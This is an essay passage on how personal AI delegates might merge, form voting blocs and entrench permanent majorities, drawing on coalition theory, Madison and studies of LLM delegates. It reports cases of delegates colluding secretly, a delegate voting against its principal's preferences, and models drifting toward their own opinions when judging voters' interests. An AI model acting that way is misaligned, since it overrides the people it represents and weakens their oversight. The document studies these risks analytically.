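| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 expels 4 |

The weaker delegate in each pair sees that it would be next, so it refuses to take part. All three stay, even though no court protects them.

This protection depends on how power is divided, and each of the three delegates would be less safe if their power were equal. If each had a power of 4, any two could safely expel the third, because neither would then have more than half of the remaining power.

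Being strong doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a delegate with power 10 joins three others with powers 3, 4 and 5. The three weaker delegates have a combined power of 12, so they can expel the strong one, and they know their coalition will be stable afterwards. The strong delegate can't win any of them over, because it could expel its allies once the others were gone.

If it first gave up half its power, it could ally with the other delegate that has 5. Together they would have 10 out of 17, enough to expel the other two, and neither could then expel its partner. In related work on juntas, Acemoglu and colleagues find that members may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition. A delegate might similarly accept a limit on its computing power to become a safer partner.

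In this model, the delegates can't promise not to betray each other. The risk of betrayal keeps the delegates with powers of 3 and 4 from acting together against the delegate with 5. If a binding merger combines them into a joint agent that gives each principal's goals a fixed weight, the stronger one can no longer expel the weaker one. The joint agent has a power of 7 and can take everything from the third delegate.

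The delegate with 5 can foresee this and offer either of the others better terms. Each of the three therefore has a reason to merge before the other two do. All three could merge, but two founders who leave out the third have more to share between them. Better ways of verifying a joint agent would make its founders safer but put anyone they left out in greater danger.

A state that protects everyone's property would prevent such expulsions, but members might still want to keep a coalition small. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that a coalition competing for a fixed prize should be just large enough to win. For example, if any two of three neighbours can decide how to divide £90, two of them can take £45 each instead of the £30 each would get from an equal split among all three. Acemoglu and colleagues find that coalitions of this minimum size form in their model of democracies,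 while ruling coalitions in nondemocracies are larger.

Delegates that create new wealth have less reason to exclude people than those that divide existing wealth. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026) notes that larger coalitions can form when the advantages of size, legitimacy or shared risk outweigh each member's wish for a bigger share. For example, a bloc that runs a power grid may want every household to join, while one that divides a fixed council budget gains by leaving out almost half of them.

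### Balancing against the strongest

Balance-of-power theory, from international relations, predicts that states will join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. The three delegates that combine against the one with a power of 10 are an example. Delegates might also join forces against a fast-growing joint agent, so a small bloc could lead others to form a larger one.

Historically, such alliances have helped to preserve independence partly because their members could change sides. If one ally became too strong, its partners might join their former enemy against it. Delegates that have merged can no longer do this. If the delegates with power 3, 4 and 5 merge to defeat the one with 10, their joint agent has a power of 12 and nobody is left to restrain it.

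Balancing can also fail without any mergers. Kokotajlo points out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one, but usually don't try. He expected AI projects to form two or three coalitions of roughly equal strength. With three, the weakest can keep the other two in balance by threatening to join either one. With only two, there is no third coalition to do this, and each may try to merge with or attack the other before falling behind.

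The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2026 that independent agency may shift from smaller agents to the larger systems they form, even if they never formally merge. People can survive without much help because they evolved in a world with no trade networks or internet. As communication gets easier, minds can specialise and get everything else from others. Each mind becomes less able to manage alone, while the system they form becomes more self-sufficient.

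Millidge compares this to the origin of multicellular animals. A liver cell has lost the ability to live and reproduce independently and depends on the rest of the body for almost everything, while the body as a whole can look after itself. He thinks easy coordination could similarly turn an economy of separate firms into something that acts much like one enormous firm. The choice Dai describes between trading and merging would then make little difference in the end.

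He assumes that minds can exchange information at very high speed and merge parts of themselves, and he calls the argument speculative. He accepts the speed of light as one limit. A mind that could wait minutes or hours for signals might still span the inner solar system, but minds farther away would have to act independently. He also considers that a dominant type of mind might have weaknesses that others could exploit, which would preserve some diversity, but he doubts that very powerful minds would have such obvious weaknesses. He thinks competition would probably override a desire for autonomy.

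The comparison with a body is imperfect for delegates because cells in one body normally carry almost the same genes, so their evolutionary interests largely coincide. Ruth and Ines would still disagree about the lorries, even if their delegates became too specialised to function alone. But Ruth would find it harder to leave, because a delegate that relied on a network for legal advice, market information and much of its reasoning would be of little use outside it. Her outside option could become worthless without anyone asking her to approve a merger.

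### One bloc, a few or many

A single bloc is most likely to form if each new member leaves the others better off and outsiders can't enjoy the gains without joining. Members would also need a reliable way to bind themselves to an agreement. The bloc would form faster if no law protected non-members, because people would then join out of fear as well as for the benefits. The first mergers might still need outside help or cost savings to get through the stage when outsiders gain the most.

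A few blocs are more likely if the benefits of size run out before everyone has joined. Suppose there are twelve delegates, and each member of a bloc of n gains 12n − n² pounds. Members of a bloc of six gain £36 each, but a seventh member would reduce this to £35. The six therefore refuse to admit anyone else, and the remaining six do best by forming a bloc of their own. Merging the two blocs would reduce everyone's gain to zero. Rival blocs could also persist despite large gains from merging if neither could verify the other's promises, or if both kept holding out for better terms.

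Many delegates could stay separate if contracts between them captured most of the gains from merging and a state protected those who refused to join. They would also need enough knowledge and computing power to manage outside any bloc. Kulveit expects corporations and states to have AIs too, which would make this need greater. Free riding would help keep delegates apart, but it would leave shared goods unfunded unless the state could tax people to pay for them.

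Coalition size may vary by subject. The same twelve delegates might run a single electricity network together, split into two blocs over whether to build on a nearby field, and each choose a doctor for its own principal.

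## Voting blocs and permanent majorities

Krier wants equal votes on some matters, which would limit what wealth can buy, because a delegate with a thousand times another's computing budget would still have one vote. But equal votes don't stop delegates from agreeing to vote together, which can give a group influence far out of proportion to its share of the votes.

### What a bloc gains

Suppose 101 residents vote on a series of proposals, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. A resident's vote decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens 8.0 per cent of the time. The geneticist Lionel Penrose measured voting power this way in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at a similar measure in 1965. Banzhaf applied it to a county board in New York State and found that three of its six members had no power, because any two of the other three could outvote everyone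 else.

Suppose 11 residents agree to vote among themselves first and then all back whatever most of them prefer. The bloc decides the result 75 per cent of the time, failing only when the other 90 residents split very unevenly. Any given member decides the bloc's vote when the other ten split evenly, which happens 24.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives each member an 18.6 per cent chance of deciding the final result.

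| Chance of deciding the result | No bloc | Bloc of 11 | Bloc of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | – | 18.6% | 11.2% |
| Each outsider | 8.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Average resident | 8.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Outsiders can respond with blocs of their own. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) gives an example with nine voters. With no blocs, each voter decides the result 27.3 per cent of the time. If three of them form a bloc, this rises to 39.1 per cent for each member and falls to 15.6 per cent for each of the other six. If those six then form two blocs of three, the figure is 25 per cent for everyone. The six gain influence by responding, but all nine voters have less than if nobody had formed a bloc.

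This is an unusual prisoner's dilemma because joining a bloc is the selfish act. Blocs lower voters' average power because they magnify small margins. A bloc that splits 6 to 5 internally casts all 11 votes for one side, so the final result more often goes against what most voters wanted. Gelman suspects that no arrangement of blocs is stable, since some group can always gain by regrouping. The nine voters, for example, could dissolve their three blocs and return to where they started.

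When a single bloc forms among many separate voters, the best size for its members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters. For the 101 residents, that gives 14, but a bloc with an even number of members wastes a vote, and the exact best size is 13.

All these figures assume that nobody can predict the votes. People who always agree gain nothing from a bloc, because they would vote together anyway. Gelman estimates that three voters all gain from forming a bloc if each has a 21 to 79 per cent chance of voting yes. A bloc therefore suits people who often disagree, and each member must sometimes support things she opposes. In return, a member of the bloc of 11 gets the result she wants 59 per cent of the time instead of 54, while an outsider gets it 52 per cent.

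### Any majority can be outbid

Many votes decide how to divide something. Riker argued that coalitions in such votes should be just large enough to win, provided the players can pay each other and know what everyone else is doing. He expected larger coalitions where members were unsure of each other, because a few extra votes protect against desertion. Delegates that could verify each other's promises would need fewer extra votes, so they could leave more people out.

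A winning coalition of the smallest size is easy to break, as a game called divide-the-dollar shows. Suppose any two of the three neighbours can again decide how to divide £90, this time every year, and Ruth and Omar agree to take £45 each. Ines then offers Omar £50 and keeps £40. Ruth, who now gets nothing, can offer Ines £45, and Omar then has to make his own offer. Any division can be overturned this way, because if one person gets any money, the other two can take that share and split it between them.

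Many theorists regarded this cycling as a defect of majority rule, since the result depends on who makes the last offer. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that cycling protects minorities. If one outcome could defeat all the others, those who disliked it could not hope to change it by voting and would have less reason to accept the system. When any majority can break up, today's losers can expect to win some other time, so they have reason to keep taking part. Unstable policies therefore make the political system more stable.

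In the example, if each pair of neighbours were equally likely to win each year and split the money evenly, each neighbour would average £30 a year, the same as from equal shares. But the wins might not be spread evenly. If Ruth and Omar get on well and neither likes dealing with Ines, she could lose for years even though she is always free to make a better offer. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1981 that real legislatures change course much less than the theory suggests.

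One reason may be that people find it slow and awkward to change partners. Krier's delegates could regroup in a nanosecond, so they might behave much more as the theory predicts than human legislators do. At that speed, bargaining could cycle millions of times before a vote, and something would have to stop it. A deadline would favour whichever delegate made the last offer. The delegates in the winning pair would prefer to stop the bargaining by making their agreement impossible to break.

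### How a majority becomes permanent

Suppose Ruth's and Omar's delegates sign a contract to share the £90 equally every year, with a penalty for dealing with Ines. The most Ines can offer Omar is the whole £90, which is £45 more than he already gets. Any penalty above £45 a year therefore keeps him in the coalition, as long as a court or some other mechanism can enforce it. Ruth and Omar have become a permanent majority, a fixed group that wins every vote. After ten years they have £450 each and Ines has nothing.

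A merger achieves the same result without a penalty, because it leaves no separate delegate for Ines to buy off. She could make the joint agent an offer, but it would accept only if the offer raised the weighted sum of Ruth's and Omar's utilities. If there is only money to divide, Ruth and Omar can already take anything she could offer.

Before anyone has signed, a binding deal offers no gain on average. Each neighbour has a two in three chance of being in the winning pair, and two thirds of £45 is £30 a year, the same as shifting coalitions would bring. The deal only adds the risk of getting nothing permanently. The neighbours would be wise to agree that none of them will sign one. But if they can't rely on that agreement, each has a reason to sign before the other two sign with each other, like the delegates with powers of 3, 4 and 5.

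A bloc of 51 of the 101 residents wins every vote. How much this hurts the other 50 depends on what is being decided. On unconnected yes-or-no questions, an outsider still gets the result she wants half the time by luck, compared with 54 per cent when nobody forms a bloc. If the bloc is dividing money, she gets none of it. A bloc can also turn a yes-or-no question into one about dividing money, for example by voting for a new road and making the outsiders pay for it.

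The members of a large bloc aren't necessarily safe either. Within the 51, a group of 26 could agree to vote together and would then decide for all 101 residents. No inner group can do this in a merger with fixed weights, so joining a merged majority is safer than joining a bloc. This also removes one way the majority might have split.

### Losing every time with an equal vote

Ines has reason to complain even though she has as many votes as Ruth and Omar. The legal scholar Lani Guinier explained why in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). One of her examples comes from a children's magazine, in which four children raise their hands to play tag and two to play hide-and-seek. The magazine asked readers which game the children would play. Guinier's four-year-old son answered that they would play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek.

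Guinier thought majority rule was fair when majorities shift. People who win today then have a reason to treat the losers well, because they may lose tomorrow. A majority that can't lose has no such reason and doesn't need to consult anyone else. She was thinking mainly of Black voters in places where a white majority consistently voted against the candidates Black voters preferred. Their ballots counted the same as everyone else's but never affected what the government did.

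One objection is that some people lose repeatedly because most others disagree with them each time, which is how voting is supposed to work. Guaranteeing victories to every group that keeps losing could also help groups with harmful aims. Guinier's principle of taking turns is less demanding, since the two children who prefer hide-and-seek would still have to play tag some of the time. But it doesn't specify which groups deserve a turn, and it can't be applied to some decisions, such as whether to build a bridge.

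The objection is weaker against a bloc of delegates. Suppose all 50 outsiders favour a proposal, along with 25 members of the bloc of 51. The other 26 members oppose it, so the bloc casts all 51 votes against it, and the proposal fails although 75 of the 101 residents wanted it. The outsiders lose even though most residents agree with them, and they may have nothing in common except that their delegates were slower to join the bloc.

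### Blocs among token holders

Some online organisations already vote in public and let software carry out the decisions. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. Most DAOs give members votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Observers can learn little about who controls a DAO from its number of accounts, because one person can own many accounts and several owners can vote together.

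*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2023) proposes a measure called voting-bloc entropy. It groups voters who want the same results across a series of votes, then measures how evenly the tokens are spread among the groups. The simplest version depends only on the largest group, and is the number of times you would have to halve the total to get down to that group's share. If four people own a quarter of the tokens each and all want different things, the score is 2. If two of them always want the same thing, the largest group has half the tokens and the score falls to 1. If one group held all the tokens, the score would be 0.

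Austgen and colleagues treat token holders who don't vote as a bloc, which they call the inactivity whale, after the slang term for a large token holder. Their absence gives more power to those who do vote. If the holders of half the tokens don't vote and the remaining small holders favour a proposal by two to one, large holders with only 12.6 per cent of the tokens can defeat it. Delegating votes can therefore spread power by breaking up the inactive bloc, provided the tokens go to several representatives who disagree with each other. Personal delegates would never be too busy to vote, so they could be an improvement on this measure. Delegated voting among people hasn't always spread power in practice, and the Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) lists low participation and concentrated votes among the problems with it.

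In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, a later study, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the scores of 34 DAOs from their voting records. They sorted voters into three groups for each set of ten proposals. Among the seven DAOs whose averages they list, the lending service Aave had the lowest score, 0.54, and Optimism had the highest, 0.99. These averages correspond to a largest group with roughly 69 per cent of the tokens in Aave and 50 per cent in Optimism.

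These figures don't show that each DAO has a permanent majority. Participation averaged 0.7 per cent in Aave and 20 per cent in Optimism, so the largest group may often have been people who didn't vote. Sorting voters into only three groups also guarantees that one group will have at least a third of the tokens. Fábrega and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare DAOs.

They tested the measure on the trading platform Uniswap, which discusses proposals in a first round of voting and decides on them in a second. The first round is meant to build agreement, so the score should fall between the rounds, and it did, from 0.78 to 0.66. Measures based only on who owns the tokens would have missed the change. But a fall in the score can't show whether people made a deal, changed their minds, or skipped a round. A regulator using the measure on delegates could therefore spot those that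 vote together without being able to tell a secret bloc from a group that agrees.

Secrecy can weaken voting blocs or help enforce them. When votes are public, some token holders follow influential members to protect their own reputations, so secret ballots should weaken blocs. They should also make bribery harder, because nobody can check whether a bribed voter voted as agreed. But Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", which buys votes confidentially and uses secure hardware to ensure that people get paid only if they vote as directed. Delegates could use similar technology to enforce a secret bloc.

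Published vote totals can help a briber too. *B-Privacy* describes adding a little random noise to the totals. In tests on 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs, the noise made the paper's measure of the cost of bribery about 3.5 times higher on average.

### AI delegates that vote

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, wants to give delegates a role in ordinary politics. His 2026 essay *Building Political Superintelligence*, published by Free Systems, the lab he founded, calls for AI tools that help people and institutions understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He divides the task into making people better informed, representing them faithfully, and governing the AI itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 451*, quotes Hall describing a "tireless, automated delegate" for everyone that could monitor politics, suggest how to vote, or even make policy alongside human supervisors.

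Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how Hall and two colleagues tested this with a class of 30 students. The students voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later explained their views to an agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents then voted on the same proposals without seeing the students' answers. They matched their students 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Two agents matched on all ten proposals. One of their students had asked for the hardest possible questions, and the other had told the agent to argue with him.

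An agent with a 62 per cent match passes on little of its principal's voting power. If its mistakes are random, it votes as she wants 62 per cent of the time and the opposite way 38 per cent, for a net effect of 24 percentage points. Among the 101, using such an agent would cut a resident's chance of deciding the result from 8 per cent to about 2. Better models and longer interviews would probably improve the match, although Hall found that on many issues the students themselves weren't sure what they thought.

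A week later, the agents met as a legislature. Each had 100 tokens for buying and selling votes on three divisive proposals, and the software enforced every deal. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and used the tokens to buy votes on the other two. Most agents traded less shrewdly. They often paid others who were already voting their way, and one voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason.

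The class had binding deals but formed nothing like Riker's smallest winning coalition, which requires knowing whose vote is worth buying. This is weak evidence about more capable agents, especially since the tokens had no value outside the game. Hall thinks the agents also needed to know how strongly their students felt, because vote trading depends as much on the strength of a preference as on its direction.

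Other recent projects keep people closer to the decision. In *HABERMOLT* (2026), agents deliberate with one another on their users' behalf. The Japanese party Team Mirai uses an AI chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, which its human lawmakers may submit. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, the party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026.

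AI delegates may first acquire real power in shareholder votes. Two advisory firms control more than 90 per cent of the market for advice on how to cast these votes, and JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system for assets worth $7 trillion. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall worries that three AI systems could come to control 80 per cent of these votes. Companies and activists would then tailor their proposals to three models instead of persuading millions of shareholders. Hall reversed his own delegate's advice by tampering with the text of a proposal.

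Millions of delegates that run on one model may read a proposal the same way and make the same mistakes, even if each has different instructions. They would then form a bloc that nobody had agreed to join. Hall recommends offering people models with a range of political outlooks, and treating an AI as one adviser among several instead of letting it vote alone.

Readers of Hall's essay raised other objections in the comments on Free Systems. Several asked who would own and pay for the delegates, noting that social media also promised to empower people before its business model got in the way. One argued that politicians would ban any AI that really fought for voters. Hall agreed that governments might suppress delegates for spreading ideas that officials considered dangerous, and added that companies might do the same when a user's interests conflicted with their own.

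Another reader thought Hall had underestimated the difference between a tool that informs a citizen and a delegate that acts for her. A citizen who gets bad advice from a tool still casts her own vote and can change sides next time. But a delegate that can commit her vote in advance can also commit her to a majority she will later want to leave, or shut her out of one before she knows it is forming.

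## Factions, crossing loyalties and constitutional limits

James Madison's main worry when he defended the proposed American constitution was also a majority that can't lose. In *Federalist Paper #10*, a newspaper essay from November 1787, he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, whose shared passion or interest goes against other people's rights or the good of the whole community. He thought a large country could keep such groups from doing much harm. Part of his reasoning depends on how hard it was to organise in 1787, and delegates would make organising easier.

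### Why Madison wanted a large republic

His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can get rid of factions. That would require abolishing liberty, which is worse than the problem, or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible.
2. A constitution can therefore only limit the harm that factions do. If a faction is a minority, the majority can vote it down.
3. A majority faction needs a shared motive and the ability to act together. Morality and religion won't restrain it, so the constitution has to take away one or the other.
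4. A large republic weakens both. It contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive. If it does share one, its members find it harder to "discover their own strength" and act together.

Madison added that people with dishonest plans distrust one another, so they are less willing to talk as their number grows. *Federalist 51*, which historians usually attribute to him too, argues that if the small state of Rhode Island stood alone, its majorities would oppress people so often that the factions themselves would soon ask for a ruler independent of the voters.

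The fourth step assumes both that people's interests are diverse and that communication is difficult. Delegates would remove the difficulty, since they could poll a whole country in seconds to find out whether a majority supported a given plan. They could also overcome distrust. Suppose everyone who hears of a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot among 10 people stays secret about 90 per cent of the time, but one among 500 stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time. Delegates that used the conditional disclosure DiGiovanni and Clifton describe would reveal their intentions only to others bound by the same terms, so a large plot might be almost as safe as a small one.

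The claim about diverse interests is stronger, but delegates weaken it too. Groups that want different things can still form a majority if they trade votes or share money they take from everyone else. Madison saw that taxes give any majority a motive to do this, because each shilling it charges the minority is one it doesn't have to pay. In his time, dozens of small interests would have struggled to find each other and agree on shares, but Krier's delegates could do it almost instantly. A country's many interests therefore protect minorities only if something makes those interests reluctant to combine against each other.

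### Opponents who are also allies

People may be reluctant to have their delegates merge into a coalition because they need today's opponents as allies on other issues. The sociologist Georg Simmel observed in 1908 that a modern person belongs to many groups whose memberships only partly overlap. The political scientist David Truman argued in 1951 that these overlaps restrain organised interests, since a group that makes extreme demands may lose members who also belong to groups on the other side. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960 that democracies are more stable when people have ties that pull them in different directions.

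Political scientists call a lasting division in society a cleavage. Two cleavages cross-cut when knowing a person's side on one doesn't help you predict their side on the other. The table shows two invented towns of 100 residents that must each decide whether to allow night lorries and whether to build new houses.

| What residents want | Crossing town | Aligned town |
|---|---|---|
| No lorries, new houses | 36 | 60 |
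| No lorries, no houses | 24 | 0 |
| Lorries, new houses | 24 | 0 |
| Lorries, no houses | 16 | 40 |

Both towns vote 60 to 40 against the lorries and 60 to 40 for the houses. In the aligned town, the same 40 people lose both times. In the crossing town, only 16 people lose both times, and 48 win one vote and lose the other.

Suppose the 60 opponents of the lorries consider making the other 40 residents pay for all road repairs. In the aligned town, they would risk nothing by doing so. In the crossing town, 36 of them also want the houses, and they need the votes of the 24 people who want both houses and lorries. If those 24 took offence and abstained, the houses would be voted down by 40 to 36.

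Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, scores this as 1 minus Cramér's V, a standard measure of how closely two ways of dividing people match. The crossing town scores 1 and the aligned town scores 0. A town with groups of 48, 12, 12 and 28, in the order of the table, would score 0.5. Counting the groups in a society doesn't show whether the same people are on the same side each time.

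### What the evidence from civil wars can show

Most of the quantitative evidence is about whether countries fall into civil war. In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, Gubler and Selway (2012) analyzed data from over 100 countries and found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such countries struggle to recruit because fewer people identify with an ethnic cause, leaders have less social control over potential recruits, and members of the ethnic group communicate less with each other.

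Selway's *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010) looked only at ethnicity and religion. The degree to which the two cross-cut each other was a significant predictor of civil war when he let its effect vary with how ethnically divided a country was. He acknowledged that this measure may mean little in countries such as Malaysia, where ethnicity and religion are almost inseparable, and that his surveys may leave out countries that had recently been at war.

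Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, found a similar pattern for values and attitudes. Most cultural differences within a country are between members of the same ethnic group, but civil conflict is more likely in countries where culture and ethnicity overlap more.

Other findings are less favourable to the theory. Fearon and Laitin (2003) compared countries with similar average incomes and found that discrimination against minority languages or religions did not predict a higher risk of civil war. Selway (2017), in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict*, reviewed more than 50 studies of inequality between groups, which is high when wealth or power lines up with ethnicity. He was confident that this inequality makes civil wars more likely to start, but the results for riots were inconsistent, and there were too few studies of smaller conflicts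 outside the United States to draw a conclusion.

Countries with crossing cleavages may also differ from others in unmeasured ways. A delegate deciding whether to join a voting bloc is also in a very different position from a potential rebel. One of Gubler and Selway's three explanations, limited communication within a group, would not apply to delegates. Their first explanation applies best to them, since a person with divided loyalties has less reason to support one side in everything.

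### Dahl's criticism of Madison

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Madison overestimated how much constitutional checks prevent tyranny. Dahl thought that having many independent groups in a society makes it hard for anyone to tyrannise the rest, and that without this social check, the formal checks between branches of government would probably fail. Britain, for example, has remained a democracy although its government normally controls the majority in Parliament. Dahl thought constitutional rules mattered mainly because they help some groups and handicap others.

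Kesler (2020) recounts that Martin Diamond, a scholar who admired Madison, read the *Federalist* essays as relying above all on the country's size and variety, and less on the separation of powers.

If Dahl is right, a well-designed constitution for delegates would not be enough on its own to make them safe. The society he described had unions, churches, businesses and local parties that were independent of one another because different people ran them. If delegates took over much of the work of running these groups, the checks would depend on whether the delegates stayed independent of one another and still acted on the mixed loyalties of the people they served.

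### Whether delegates would preserve the crossings

Delegates could express these mixed loyalties better than elections do. A resident of the crossing town who dislikes both lorries and houses may have to choose between two parties that each share only one of her views. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each bill according to its owner's preferences, so she would no longer have to choose. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) provides some evidence that this could work. Language models predicted citizens' policy choices better than a rule that assumed people always agree with their favourite party or politician. But the thesis warns that people who trust such agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting for.

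A delegate with little information about its principal may rely on what people like her usually think. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two language models to predict Americans' votes in three presidential elections from each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The predictions were right about 85 per cent of the time, but the models' estimates of how a group had voted could be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, because errors about members of the same group tended to go in the same direction.

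Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because a consistent mistake appears every time. Telling a model to be fair could double the error for a group. Removing gender from the profiles reduced the largest error for either gender by 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 per cent for a small Llama model. But removing race increased the average error across racial groups by more than 40 per cent.

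Qi and colleagues also describe earlier work in which simulated voters differed more by gender, ethnicity, age and education than real voters did. This kind of mistake could make a crossing society vote like an aligned one without changing any result. Suppose the delegates in the crossing town know everyone's view on lorries but assume that people who oppose lorries usually want houses, and that people who want lorries usually don't. They vote wrongly on the houses for 12 of the 24 people in each of the two mixed groups. The houses still win by 60 to 40, and 88 per cent of votes are correct. But the votes now divide the town into groups of 48, 12, 12 and 28, so its score falls from 1 to 0.5. A politician studying the votes would see a much more reliable majority than really existed.

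Delegates that had talked with their principals for years would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they might still lean the same way when judging what was good for someone. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two instructions, using 100 invented American voters. Under the first, a model predicted how each person would vote. Under the second, it estimated how much each person would benefit from a policy in the short and long term, and voted accordingly.

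On disputed policies, instructing the model to give more weight to long-term benefits moved the votes towards the model's own opinion, which the researchers measured by asking it without describing a voter. Agreement with that opinion rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. On policies where experts largely agree, the same instruction moved the votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent.

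These models are now old, and the voters weren't real people who could object. But better models won't remove the choice between the two instructions. A delegate that only copies Ruth's opinions will also copy her mistakes, while one that decides what is good for her may decide much the same for Omar and Ines.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Buying delegates from different companies may not make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models,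 even when different companies had built them.

People may still have good reason to choose similar delegates. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it fails in the same cases. Ruth and her neighbours would each want the most accurate delegate they could afford.

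Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer models. They measured how different the models' writing was by compressing pairs of answers together, since similar texts compress into less space. They then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones. Choosing delegates for their differences could therefore reduce shared failures, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

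Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what "chance" means in such comparisons. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right. On average, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of the questions, whereas a calculation based only on their overall accuracy of 50 per cent would predict 50 per cent. When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of it reversed.

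They also found the opposite problem. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and the similarity became visible only after they added models from other companies. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample makes the same mistake, it counts the question as hard.

The right remedy depends on why delegates fail together, though the wrong side wins the vote whatever the reason. If the cause is shared training, a wider choice of suppliers should help. If some proposals are simply hard to judge, more suppliers won't help, and people would do better to delay the vote or decide for themselves.

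### Rules that weaken a bloc

A constitution can also make it harder for a majority to use its power, most simply by requiring more votes. Among 101 residents, a two-thirds rule raises the number needed from 51 to 68. It also makes leaving people out less profitable. If the winners divide £101 equally among themselves, each gets £1.98 when there are 51 of them, but only £1.49 when there are 68.

The drawback is that any 34 residents can now stop a change that everyone else wants. Madison objected to such rules in *Federalist 58* because a minority could use its veto to avoid fair sacrifices or demand favours. A bloc that gathered 68 votes once could also pass a law in its own favour, and would then need only 34 loyal members to prevent a repeal. Delegates that lean alike could pass the threshold without real agreement among their principals. For example, the 92 per cent support for immigration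 in Fulay and colleagues' experiment would clear almost any threshold.

Another approach is to divide power among several governments. *Federalist 51* says the American system provides a "double security" by splitting power between the states and the national government, then splitting each share among separate branches. It also says each branch needs a will of its own, so that its members' ambitions make them resist the others. Delegates could undermine this if the same bloc acted in every branch, or if officials in different branches relied on the same model.

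Dividing people into districts can even help a small bloc. Suppose 99 residents live in three wards of 33, and a proposal passes if two wards support it. A bloc of 34 members, with 17 in each of two wards, can pass any proposal. Delegates could work out where their principals should move to create this distribution. Local majorities may also be harsher than national ones, as Madison feared in Rhode Island. Selway notes that countries often draw federal boundaries around ethnic groups, so regional and ethnic divisions coincide. Even when boundaries are well drawn, a ward that bans night lorries may send them through the next one.

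Entrenched rights prevent ordinary votes from deciding some matters. A constitution could, for example, bar any majority from seizing Ruth's house or shutting down her delegate. A bloc could still try to get the same result indirectly, by raising the fees for connecting her house to the power grid or denying her delegate the data it needs. A rule that everyone must pay the same taxes would stop the crudest methods, but it would still allow a tax on home batteries, which applies to everyone but costs money only to those who own one.

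Someone also has to decide what the rights mean. *Federalist 51* warns that a power independent of the majority might side with the majority or the minority, or turn against both. That warning was about hereditary rulers, but it also fits an AI judge that no voter can remove. Rights that are hard to change also preserve their authors' mistakes, and nobody today knows enough about superintelligent delegates to write rules for them that will never need correcting.

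### Counting similar votes for less

Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits and charges the square of the number of votes they buy on an issue, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. People can show how strongly they feel, but dominating a single issue quickly becomes expensive. A bloc can easily avoid this by spreading the votes among its members. If Ruth buys one vote for her cause and persuades nine others to do the same, the ten votes cost 10 credits instead of 100.

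In *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022), Glen Weyl, Joel Miller and Leon Erichsen proposed discounting support from people who are closely connected, so that agreement between different groups counts for more. In a simple version, the system takes the square root of the total credits each group spends. Ten people who spend 1 credit each then get about 3.2 votes in total if they belong to the same group, but still get 10 if they belong to ten different groups.

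This would also make merging less attractive, even without merger control like that for companies. If 50 people shared an agent that spent one credit for each of them, the system could treat them as one group and give them about seven votes. They would do better to keep separate delegates, or at least to appear to have separate ones.

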